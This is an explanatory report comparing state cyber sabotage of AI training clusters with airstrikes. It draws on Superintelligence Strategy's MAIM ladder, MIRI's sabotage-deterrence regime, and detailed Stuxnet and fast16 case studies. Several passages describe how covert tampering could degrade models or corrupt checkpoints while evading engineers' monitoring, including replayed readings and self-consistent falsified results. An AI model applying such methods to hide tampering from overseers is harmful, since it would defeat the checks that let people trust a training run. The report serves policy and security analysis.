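# Cyber sabotage of AI infrastructure as an alternative to airstrikes

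## What sabotaging an AI project would mean, and why it is proposed

Cyber sabotage of AI infrastructure means using computers to interfere with the machines on which a rival is building an AI system. Since 2025, some strategists have discussed it as a way for states to stop an AI project that looks dangerous or breaks an international limit, and as a substitute for bombing the building where the project runs. Their model is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and was discovered in 2010. Part of the appeal is deniability, since a sabotaged training run might look like an ordinary engineering failure, while an airstrike is usually easy to attribute and may also kill people. How well the comparison with centrifuges holds depends on what an AI project consists of, which parts its owners can replace, and how fast.

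### Clusters, weights and checkpoints

Developers build the most capable AI models on training clusters, which combine specialised chips with the storage, network, power and cooling they need. For the largest models, many thousands of chips work together on one calculation. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* mentions "vast amounts of electricity" and "sophisticated cooling systems" among the requirements. Software splits the work among the chips, which repeatedly exchange results over a fast internal network, so a fault in a small part of the cluster can delay the whole training run. Storage supplies the training data, and staff monitor the run, replace failed parts and decide how to respond to abnormal readings. An outsider could interfere at any of these points, or with the suppliers behind them.

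The cluster produces a set of numbers called the model weights, which determine what the model can do. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them slightly at each step until the model predicts its training data well. At two bytes each, one trillion weights take up two terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive, although the cluster that produced them may fill a building. A thief can therefore steal the model without touching the cluster's hardware. Once a copy of the finished weights is stored elsewhere, destroying the cluster no longer deprives the developer of the model.

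Parts fail all the time in clusters of this size, so developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training. If a run saves a checkpoint every hour and then crashes, the developer loses at most an hour of progress plus the time it takes to restart, whereas centrifuges have no comparable backup.

An AI project also involves more than a single long training run. Training used to take up most of AI computing budgets, but Brookings notes that running the models and doing further research on them appear to take a growing share. The more a project's progress comes from many smaller jobs, the less a saboteur gains by spoiling any one of them.

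### Four aims of interference

"Sabotage" can mean at least four things here, and they differ in what the victim loses and for how long.

An attacker may want to stop a training run. The victim notices at once and loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time the cluster is down. The attacker may not have to break anything, because owners who no longer trust a machine may switch it off themselves. *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Japan took its Fugaku research supercomputer offline in November 2026 after intruders planted malware and stole the credentials of more than 4,500 users.

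Damage to equipment lasts longer, because checkpoints cannot replace burnt-out chips or electrical transformers. The delay depends on spare parts and supply chains, and a state under export controls may wait far longer than one that can reorder freely.

Destroying data means erasing weights, checkpoints, code or training data. The OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) describes a small case in which a Beijing engineer deleted 89 terabytes of models and training data to free server space for personal use, crippling the employer's AI research. The summary is AI-generated, so its details need some caution, and the engineer was an insider with no reported tie to a state. Still, the case suggests that one person with the right access can do a lot of damage. The obvious defence is to keep a copy elsewhere, since an attacker would have to reach every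 copy to do lasting harm.

The last aim is to degrade the model without the developer noticing. The training run finishes, or seems to, but the model is worse than it should be. Checkpoints may not help, since each one saves the corruption along with the progress, and the developer has to work out when the corruption began before going back to a clean copy. This aim is the closest to the Stuxnet idea, and it probably requires the most knowledge of the target, because the attacker has to change the outcome without setting off the alarms that engineers already have for ordinary faults.

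### The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The best-known version of the proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that rival powers already live under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that plays on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is complete. The paper arranges the means of doing so as a ladder, and the right-hand column below matches its rungs to the four aims.

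| Rung | Examples from Hendrycks and colleagues | Aim it would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's workplace messages, staff devices and facilities | None directly; it finds the targets |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading training runs, tampering with weights or data, making chips fail more often | Degrading the result; slow damage to equipment |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacks on cooling systems, data centers or nearby power plants; deleting code | Stopping a run; damaging equipment; destroying data |
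| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on data centers or their power plants | Damaging equipment |
| Broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centers; threats to assets unrelated to AI | Pressure on the state as a whole |

Their diagram oddly puts the theft of model weights on the covert sabotage rung, above espionage, even though copying the weights leaves the project running as before. Intelligence agencies might well see such theft as ordinary spying. If the two sides put the same act on different rungs, the ladder could cause the misunderstanding it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that AI powers must clarify the ladder in advance.

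*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state racing toward superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens its rivals' survival whether or not it can control the system. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may win a "strategic monopoly" on power, and other states would then survive at its discretion. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project early. They may have little time, because once AI systems do AI research on their own, even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of development into a year. As a precedent, the paper notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though the precedent is weakened by the fact that it never did so.

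The dilemma explains why a state might want to stop a rival's project, but Hendrycks and colleagues make a separate case for using malware rather than missiles. Developers cannot currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. The three therefore judge physical strikes "likely unnecessary" and urge states to expand their cyberattack capabilities to avoid such strikes. Training runs are hard to predict even without sabotage, which can hide an attack, and the three expect some cyberattacks to severely disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout".

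Any comparison with airstrikes depends on these claims, which "Superintelligence Strategy" supports with analogy and argument but no measurements. A reader could accept the whole dilemma and still doubt that a hidden attack would set a well-run cluster back more than a few days. Critics have raised other objections to MAIM, including that there is no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable.

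### Sabotage as a way to hold a limit

In MAIM, each state protects itself from a rival's bid for dominance. States could use the same tools to keep everyone's AI capabilities below a common limit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which AI capabilities stay low because every country expects the others to interfere with any project that goes too far. Countries may actually carry out sabotage, or the threat of it may be enough.

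Barnett and Scher say that the regime could come about without any international cooperation, and they treat formal agreements as an optional addition. Governments might, for instance, write down which capabilities are off limits, or ban data centers in bunkers and on submarines. Sabotage would then be the penalty for breaking the agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* also leans toward backing agreements with threats. It dismisses a voluntary moratorium on the ground that states will break treaties that have no threat of force behind them, and it suggests using the threat of an attack to win inspection rights.

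The arrangement's stability depends on how well states can see into each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to secretly exceed the permitted level. To keep the arrangement stable, states must be able to detect a violation and act on it in less than the breakout time. Monitoring shortens the time to detect a violation, as the observation flights of the Open Skies Treaty once did for armies. Dismantling data centers lengthens the breakout time, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

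Barnett and Scher say they are unsure that the conditions would hold. Large training runs may be fairly easy to find and disrupt, but if a dangerous capability needs only a little extra training on top of an existing model, rivals could have almost no warning. Security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model weights but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. Defenders would also learn from each attack, so attackers might be left with almost no usable methods. Barnett and Scher rate the regime's risk of war as high and consider it a poor substitute for the internationally agreed halt with verification that they prefer.

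### The legal thresholds

A legal review of any of these options would start with two provisions of the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with recognised exceptions such as action authorised by the Security Council. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an "armed attack" occurs. On the majority view, only graver uses of force count as armed attacks, so some operations breach Article 2(4) without entitling the victim to respond with force. The ban on threats also matters, because MAIM and the Threat of Sabotage regime both rely on threats.

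Neither article mentions computers. The usual guide to how they apply to cyber operations is the Tallinn Manual, which independent experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. It appeared in 2013, with a second edition in 2017. It restates existing law as the experts understand it. It isn't a treaty or NATO policy and binds nobody, but government lawyers consult it because little else is as detailed.

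### The public record so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a state using cyber sabotage against a frontier training cluster. The closest cases are physical attacks. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* recounts. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore the data held only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered using backups or copies elsewhere. These were cloud facilities, and AI training did not appear to be the target.

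ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit three sites of the technology company Yandex between October 8 and 11, 2026, including one at Sasovo that houses two of the company's three supercomputers, and later struck facilities serving Sberbank and the social network VKontakte. The attacks appeared to target Moscow's AI ambitions, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*.

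How much damage the strikes did is disputed. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reported that fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three supercomputers, that cleaning could take months, and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. Eleven days later, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). Yandex has every reason to play down the damage, but even it said the machines had yet to be "brought back online" more than two weeks after the first strike. If the company is telling the truth, the strikes set its training back by weeks but destroyed none of its chips, which suggests that airstrikes are less decisive than people tend to assume.

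As far as is publicly known, states mostly use cyber operations to steal. In July 2026, former officials told a congressional committee that US agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to take American technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Google has linked one large attack on the AI industry's software suppliers to North Korean hackers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill*. The attack was part of a wave of intrusions that stole data and left backdoors on developers' computers. A saboteur could later use such a backdoor, but nobody has reported this happening. Lack of access does not seem to be the obstacle to sabotage. An outside assessment covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found neither the data centers nor the labs secure enough to stop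 a capable state from stealing model weights.

The lack of public reports of sabotage is weak evidence that none has happened. A successful attack that quietly degraded a model would look like disappointing research results, and a company that discovered an attack might prefer not to tell its investors. Barnett and Scher suspect that much of the information on past sabotage between states is classified.

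The evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere, and none of it fits perfectly. Attacks on centrifuges and power grids show what states have done to other people's machinery through code, but that machinery could not be restored from a checkpoint, as a training run can. Engineers have measured how training runs handle faults, but mostly accidental ones. Legal texts bear on what a government could justify, but not on what it would dare to do. Theories of coercion, along with data, wargames and surveys on escalation, bear on whether a threat of sabotage would be believed and how the victim would respond, though the participants were rarely thinking about AI.

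## The Stuxnet record

Stuxnet is unusually well documented for a covert operation. Security companies analyzed its code after its discovery in 2010, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the target, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, before, during and after the attacks. The code gives a good idea of what the attackers intended, and the inspection reports show how many centrifuges were running and how much enriched uranium they produced. Neither source shows which centrifuges Stuxnet broke, so every estimate of the delay it caused involves some guesswork.

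### Two attacks on a centrifuge

Most reactors, and all uranium bombs, need uranium with more of the lighter isotope, uranium-235, than natural uranium contains. A centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning uranium gas in a tall tube at supersonic speed, as the journalist Kim Zetter explains in *Countdown to Zero Day*. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, and the plant draws off the lighter ones. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so plants pipe many together into a cascade, which passes the gas from stage to stage. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages.

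Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that Iran never got to run reliably. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who was among the first to analyse Stuxnet, describes how engineers kept the plant running despite failures. When sensors detected vibration in a centrifuge, a protection system closed valves to cut it off from the cascade, and engineers replaced it while the rest continued to operate. If the system cut off too many centrifuges in one stage, gas pressure rose there, and an exhaust valve let out the excess.

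The early version of Stuxnet turned this protection system against the centrifuges. The security company Symantec found that the attackers were developing it by November 2005 and had released it by November 2007. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1*, the code closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade. Gas kept flowing into the others and could not get out, so the pressure strained their rotors. The code also replayed 21 seconds of recorded normal readings in a loop, so the control room's screens looked normal and no alarms went off. Langner found that the code monitored the centrifuges and broke off the attack before the gas solidified. Solidified gas would have wrecked hundreds of machines at once, and the Iranians would easily have found the cause. The attackers apparently wanted the rotors to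 wear out early and the failures to look like more of the usual random breakdowns.

In 2009 the attackers switched to a cruder method. The new version raised the speed of the rotors from about 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for a quarter of an hour. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which took fifty minutes. The higher speed was close to the most an IR-1 rotor could withstand, and slowing down was risky because a rotor shakes as it passes through certain speeds. The centrifuges may never have reached the commanded speeds in the time allowed, as Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) point out in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

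Popular accounts often credit this later version with the replayed recording, but Langner says it did not use one. The code suspended the normal control program during the attack, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last value from before it began. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the rotor speed change if they had taken off their ear protection in the cascade hall.

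### What the inspectors saw

The clearest sign of trouble comes from module A26, a block of 18 cascades. According to IAEA reports tabulated by Albright and colleagues, 12 of these cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009, 10 in August and 6 in November. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges across the plant, presumably because they had broken. That was about 11 percent of the 8,692 installed at the peak in November 2009.

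Officials close to the IAEA said that up to ten percent of IR-1s could fail in a year without sabotage, or nearly 900 machines at a plant of this size. On those figures, Iran lost roughly as many centrifuges in a few months as it might have lost in a bad year anyway.

The link to Stuxnet is also circumstantial. The timing fits, and the code contains a motor frequency that matches the IR-1's almost exactly. However, the Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and colleagues worked, could not confirm that Natanz used the motor equipment the code searched for. A batch of badly made parts could also have caused the failures, although it is hard to see why such machines would have run well for months first. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, said that enemy software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". It seems likely that Stuxnet did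 some damage, but the figure of 1,000 centrifuges is probably closer to an upper estimate than a count.

What mattered for a bomb was the uranium, and its production went up. In *The Pleasures of Self-Deception* (2011), the analyst Gregory Jones calculated monthly output from the IAEA's figures:

| Period | Uranium enriched to 3.5%, kg per month | Cascades operating, at the nearest inspection given |
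|---|---|---|
| Nov 2008 – Jan 2009 | 52 | – |
| Feb – May 2009 | 53 | 30 |
| Jun – Jul 2009 | 57 | – |
| Aug – Oct 2009 | 57 | 24 |
| Nov 2009 – Jan 2010 | 78 | – |
| Jan – May 2010 | 81 | 23–24 |
| May – Aug 2010 | 80 | 23 |
| Aug – Oct 2010 | 91 | 29 |

Iran was running about a fifth fewer cascades in early 2010 than in May 2009, but it produced roughly 45 percent more enriched uranium each month because each centrifuge was doing about 75 percent more enrichment. Jones does not explain how Iran achieved this, and the centrifuges were still well short of their design performance. The cascades that Iran disconnected in A26 seem to have been mostly idle already. Twelve of the 18 were spinning without gas in November, and the number enriching was still six in February.

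Albright and colleagues noticed that Iran used more uranium gas per kilogram of product during 2010. The plant may have been running inefficiently, but they could not say whether Stuxnet was the reason.

### Estimates of the delay

Published estimates of the delay range from nothing to more than five years. Kaspersky Lab, a security company, suggested five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* Langner estimates two years. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University estimates less than three months in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, quoted by the Cato Institute, sees "only a temporary slow-down" at best. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of any impact inconclusive.

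Estimates of Stuxnet's effect differ largely because they measure different things. The attack looks serious when measured by broken centrifuges but has no visible effect when measured by kilograms of enriched uranium. The longest estimates of delay refer to the time Iran needed to build a weapon, which depends on much besides centrifuges. Jones notes that American officials said in 2010 that Iran was three to five years from a weapon because of technical problems at Natanz. Journalists then combined those statements with the news about Stuxnet and attributed the whole three to five years to the worm.

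Stuxnet may have reduced Iran's production even though total output rose. If Iran had kept all 30 cascades running at the new, higher rate per machine, it would have made about 100 kilograms a month in early 2010 instead of 80. Barzashka also concedes that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet. Jones calculated that if output had fallen in proportion to the number of cascades, Iran would have lost about four months of production over 18 months of trouble. He dismissed even that loss because output rose, which goes a bit too far. On the public data, a delay of roughly zero to four months looks defensible, but one of several years does not.

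Langner's figure of two years is harder to reconcile with those data. He thinks the attackers wanted to break machines and also to make Iranian engineers lose faith in their own competence. He points out that Pakistan got the same technology working in two years while Iran took more than ten, but Iran struggled for much of that decade before any known version of Stuxnet existed. He may be right that unexplained failures wear engineers down, but nobody outside Iran has measured how much this delayed the program.

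Barzashka goes further and argues that Stuxnet may have helped Iran on balance. She says the attack led the Iranians to guard their facilities better, while the belief that it had worked reduced the pressure on them. According to her figures for May to August 2009, quoted in the Daily Dot, the number of working centrifuges fell by more than 300, but Iran was adding almost twice as many new ones. Her claim that the attack helped Iran is a guess, because it depends on what everyone would have done without it. Her point about false confidence is more solid, and it applies to any covert sabotage whose results the attacker cannot check. A government that believes it has set its target back three years may put off other measures it still needs.

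### The price of the operation

In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Stuxnet, while Iran spent only tens of millions on defence. She stresses that these are rough, retrospective, order-of-magnitude figures. By her account, the greatest expense was intelligence. Most of the settings for controlling centrifuge pressure were not on any computer a hacker could reach, and much of what an engineer knows about running such a plant is never written down. Someone had to get this information from people, which is slow and dangerous.

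Langner argues that the code was too complex to work without thorough testing, and that the attackers must have tested it on a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges with real uranium gas inside, because empty centrifuges behave differently. In *More on Stuxnet* (2013), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes Langner's estimate that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. If so, a state that was willing to be caught could have broken the centrifuges for much less money.

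Slayton points out that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at something like $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to worry much about the cost, even if a few months' delay looks like a poor return on it. She also notes that the United States wanted to avert an Israeli air attack on Natanz. For Washington, part of the benefit may have been having an alternative to offer Israel. Any substitution was temporary. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) reports that military attacks in 2025 destroyed or disabled all of Iran's installed centrifuges, almost 22,000 in total.

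The political scientist Brandon Valeriano argues in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017) against drawing general lessons about cost from Stuxnet, because it is probably an outlier. Slayton replies that people also study Chernobyl, and that a case can deserve attention because it was influential. Both seem right, but Valeriano's objection matters more for estimating the cost of an attack on an AI cluster. Stuxnet's budget reflects an attack on one secret plant with unusual machinery, and other targets may be far cheaper or harder to attack.

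### How it got out

The computers that controlled the centrifuges were not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the early version in on an engineer's laptop or a USB stick. Contractors were the easiest route, since they had legitimate access to the plant and much weaker security than the plant did. The 2009 version could copy itself between Windows computers on a shared network or through USB sticks. Langner suspects the attackers had lost their direct way in by then.

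Stuxnet copied itself onto roughly 100,000 computers around the world, but it damaged machinery only where it found the equipment it was designed to attack. Langner's reconstruction is that contractors carried the infection to other clients, whose networks passed it on through remote connections. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller. He calls this technically impossible because the infected controllers did not carry the part of the program that spread. Albright and colleagues, writing three years before Langner, thought the wide spread was unintended. Langner finds it more likely that the attackers expected it, since the program reported each infected machine back to them.

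The attackers could not have called off Stuxnet. Nothing in the program would have removed the malicious code from controllers already infected. In August 2010, Iran's telecommunications provider cut the connection to the servers the attackers had used to monitor and update the campaign, and after that Stuxnet ran on its own.

The self-copying version was also much easier to find. VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, found it in 2010. A sample of an earlier version had sat unrecognised in a public malware collection since 2007, and Langner doubts that anyone would ever have recognised it without the later version. Identifying the target took longer. In December 2010, *The Stuxnet Computer Worm*, a report for the US Congress by Kerr, Rollins and Theohary, still described the actual target as unknown.

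On June 1, 2012, David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Stuxnet was part of a joint American and Israeli operation code-named Olympic Games. By then, the secrecy had outlasted the first version's useful life, which may be all the planners needed. Most analysts, including Slayton, now treat the attribution as settled, but neither government has officially acknowledged the operation. As a result, no government has publicly defended the attack in legal terms, even though it became the standard test case for whether a cyber operation can be a use of force because it broke machinery.

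### How Iran responded

In November 2010, Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, confirmed that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, and claimed that Iran had caught it before it did harm. This claim contradicts Ahmadinejad's admission about the centrifuges. Iran also replaced machines and cut off the attackers' servers. *Hotspot Analysis* (Center for Security Studies, ETH Zürich, 2017) adds a new cybersecurity unit to Iran's costs.

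Enrichment at Natanz stopped briefly in mid-November 2010, and Iran did not explain why. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) called the halt mysterious. Iran may have been removing Stuxnet from its systems or may have had some other problem. If it was removing Stuxnet, its own precautions stopped the entire plant, which Stuxnet itself never did.

The evidence for claims about Iran's motives is weaker. Slayton writes that Stuxnet "likely" increased Iran's resolve to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop its own cyber forces, for both attack and defence. The Cato Institute draws a similar conclusion from the growth of Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. That growth shows that Stuxnet did not discourage Iran. It is weaker evidence that Stuxnet spurred Iran on, because Iran had been expanding the plant before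 the attack and had its own reasons to continue.

### From centrifuges to clusters

Stuxnet still shapes what people think cyber operations can do, as *Stuxnet, revisited (again)* argues. The centrifuges at Natanz were fragile but mostly not scarce, though people who apply the example to AI usually picture them as both, and as failing without anyone knowing why.

Langner found that Iran could make IR-1 centrifuges faster than they broke. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in stock. Its factories relied on goods smuggled from abroad, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, but they kept up with the breakage. An AI developer under export controls might be more vulnerable than Iran was, if the attacker can ruin the chips.

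AI chips are harder to ruin than centrifuges because they have no moving parts. A centrifuge can break just from losing power. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes a blackout at Natanz after Stuxnet, in which the rotors probably shook themselves apart because they could not slow down gradually. A training cluster that loses power mostly loses the work done since its last checkpoint. The pumps, chillers and transformers around the chips are better targets for a Stuxnet-style attack, but they are ordinary industrial equipment that the owner can replace if suppliers have it in stock.

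Natanz and an AI training run differ most in how easily sabotage can be hidden. Enrichment happens inside sealed machines, and the staff at Natanz relied on a few instruments whose readings all passed through controllers the attackers had taken over. Engineers can monitor far more in a training run, including how well the model predicts its data at every step and the condition of individual chips. If something looks odd, they can go back to a checkpoint, repeat part of the run on other machines, and compare the results. Iran had no equivalent test for a broken centrifuge. To stay hidden for long, an attacker would have to keep many separate measurements consistent with one another, or cause harm too slight to affect any of them.

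Failures are common in both settings, though, which makes sabotage easier to hide. The operators at Natanz were so used to broken centrifuges that Iran released press photographs of a control screen with two marked as out of service. A few extra faults in a large cluster could also pass as normal wear, but they may not delay its work much, because it already copes with constant faults.

Preparing an attack on an AI cluster might well be cheaper than preparing Stuxnet was. Stuxnet's developers had to learn the layout of a secret plant and build a copy of part of it. Most AI clusters use commercial chips and widely available software, and a capable state could buy or rent similar equipment to practise on. Langner makes the same argument about power stations and chemical plants, which are easier to study than Natanz was because they use standard controllers from a handful of suppliers.

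An attacker's knowledge of an AI cluster would go out of date sooner than knowledge of an industrial plant. Industrial plants keep the same controllers for a decade or more, and Stuxnet exploited normal features of that equipment, which software updates would not remove. Even so, Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages per cascade over time, and Langner says such changes would have made the early version of Stuxnet useless. AI developers rewrite their training software constantly and change their hardware every few years. If an operation took as long as Stuxnet, at least two years from first development to release, the target cluster could easily be different by the time the malware was ready.

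A short delay may also matter more in AI. Three months made little difference to a nuclear programme that had been going for decades, but they could decide who gets ahead if AI systems come to do most AI research and progress speeds up as much as *Superintelligence Strategy* expects. The attack would have to take effect during that period of rapid progress, and Stuxnet's operators had no such control over timing. They were trying to wear down a slow programme over several years, so the month in which a rotor broke hardly mattered to them.

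## fast16, the malware that falsified scientific calculations

Stuxnet broke machinery, but an AI developer's main product is a set of numbers. The closest known precedent for secretly corrupting numbers is fast16, a sabotage tool from 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations while the software seemed to run normally. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), which the security company published that April, explained what the tool did, almost 21 years after it was built.

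### How it falsified results

Engineers use simulation software to predict the effects of a car crash or an explosion without staging one. The software splits the event into many small steps and does a huge amount of arithmetic at each. Training an AI model also repeats arithmetic over many steps, so fast16 resembles tampering with a training run more closely than an attack on centrifuges does.

The malware had two main parts, one that copied it between computers and one that altered chosen programs as the computer loaded them. It chose programs by checking first for a mark left by a particular Intel compiler, software that turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run, and then for 101 short patterns of instructions. SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for these patterns and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more. All were specialised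 programs for precise calculation in fields such as physics and civil engineering.

fast16 added a routine to matching programs to rescale some of the numbers in their calculations. SentinelOne describes the result as "small but systematic errors". A systematic error pushes each run in the same direction, so repeating the simulation on the same machine would seem to confirm the wrong result.

Engineers who doubted a result would probably rerun the simulation on another computer. To defeat that check, fast16 copied itself to other Windows computers on the same network so that they would produce the same errors. It did not install itself on a computer if it found any of 18 security products there. Symantec's *Fast16*, an analysis from May 2026, adds that fast16's developers built it to stay inside the target's network. The later version of Stuxnet, which exposed that operation, had no such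 limit.

### Which programs it targeted

SentinelOne named three programs that fast16 may have targeted. LS-DYNA simulates crashes, impacts and explosions, PKPM is Chinese software for designing buildings, and MOHID is a Portuguese program for modelling water. Only LS-DYNA has a known link to nuclear weapons research. SentinelOne points to evidence that Iran used it to study explosives in the Amad project, the weapons programme that Iran halted in 2003.

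It also cites reports of suspected Iranian violations of the 2015 nuclear deal. Section T of the deal bars Iran from simulating nuclear explosive devices on computers, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found that many recent Iranian studies disregard the ban. Those studies were published at least a decade after fast16, so they are weak evidence of what Iranian scientists were running in 2005.

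The evidence that fast16 targeted PKPM looks weak. Every PKPM file on SentinelOne's list with a build date is newer than the fast16 component that altered programs, most by several years. Older versions may have contained the same patterns, but the attackers cannot have had those particular files. By contrast, the LS-DYNA and MOHID files date from 2003 and 2002.

A few days after the disclosure, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* described the routine that altered simulation results. Once a simulation reached a certain stage, the code left low values unchanged, reduced higher ones linearly, and replaced the highest with a fixed value. Reversemode thought LS-DYNA was a likely target but had no "solid evidence", and guessed that the attackers wanted to make materials look stronger than they were.

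Symantec's analysis replaced that guess, confirming LS-DYNA as a target and identifying a second, similar program, AUTODYN. The code mainly checked for mathematical models of high explosives and for a material denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says it can exceed 30 only when the shock wave in an implosion bomb compresses it. Reversemode had found the numbers 19, 48 and 60 in the code but couldn't tell what they represented. They fit Symantec's reading, since 19 is close to uranium's normal density and Symantec found 48 and 60 among the densities that set how fast the reduction grew. The target was almost certainly someone simulating a nuclear weapon.

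### How large the errors were

Symantec's figures show larger errors than the word "small" suggests. In one LS-DYNA routine, the reported pressure started to fall below its true value at a density of 30 and would have reached one percent of it at 60. On a straight line between those points, the pressure is about ten percent too low at a density of 33 and about half its true value at 45. Another routine cut its output to a tenth in a single step. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a Chinese security company's response to SentinelOne, says the changes often lay beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit. Symantec's figures, published later, contradict this.

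It is also uncertain what the engineers would have seen. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that the false data made it look as if the uranium had not been squeezed hard enough to set off a chain reaction, even when it had. But when Symantec ran a test up to a density of 33, the altered software showed more compression than it should have. That makes physical sense, because a material that pushes back less is easier to squeeze. The engineers may have seen too low a pressure alongside too high a density, and Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed the inconsistency.

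David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter Zero Day that a reduction of one to five percent would probably not have looked strange. In the LS-DYNA routine described above, the error exceeds five percent once the density passes about 31.5, so the attackers may have cared more about hiding the cause of the anomaly than the anomaly itself.

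### Author, victim and effect

The published accounts agree on much of the technical evidence but draw different conclusions from it. *Fast16 Malware*, a short post by Bruce Schneier (2026) included in the table, draws firmer conclusions than SentinelOne did.

| Source | Author | Victim | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne | A state; no country named | Not identified, though LS-DYNA points toward Iran | Unknown; perhaps slower research or damaged equipment |
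| Schneier | "Probably US in origin" | Iran | No estimate |
| Antiy | The US government | Users of all three programs, including China's PKPM | Hidden design flaws that might cause failures years later |
| Symantec | No country named | A nuclear weapons project | Delay likely, but not measured |
| Zetter Zero Day | Probably the United States, Israel or another ally | Probably Iran | Wasted time and lower morale |

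The best evidence about who wrote fast16 comes from a leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They included a list of other malware that NSA operators might find on computers they hacked, with advice on what to leave alone. The advice for fast16 was "nothing to see here". An agency would give that advice about its own tool, but could also give it about an ally's. Schneier's "probably US" is a reasonable guess, though the leak fits an Israeli operation about as well. Unlike with Stuxnet, no official seems to have confirmed the story to a journalist, even anonymously.

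The leak also suggests that someone had used fast16 on real targets, since operators would have little need for advice about a tool that was never deployed. However, nobody has publicly presented an infected machine. An unknown person uploaded the only known sample to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs.

Iran is the most likely victim. According to Albright, academic publications show that Iranians were using LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time. Zetter Zero Day says nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran, but Albright, whom it quotes, does not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. American intelligence agencies later judged that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed the work had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it did resume, but on a much smaller scale and only on computers. If so, there were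 few physical tests that could have shown that the simulations were wrong.

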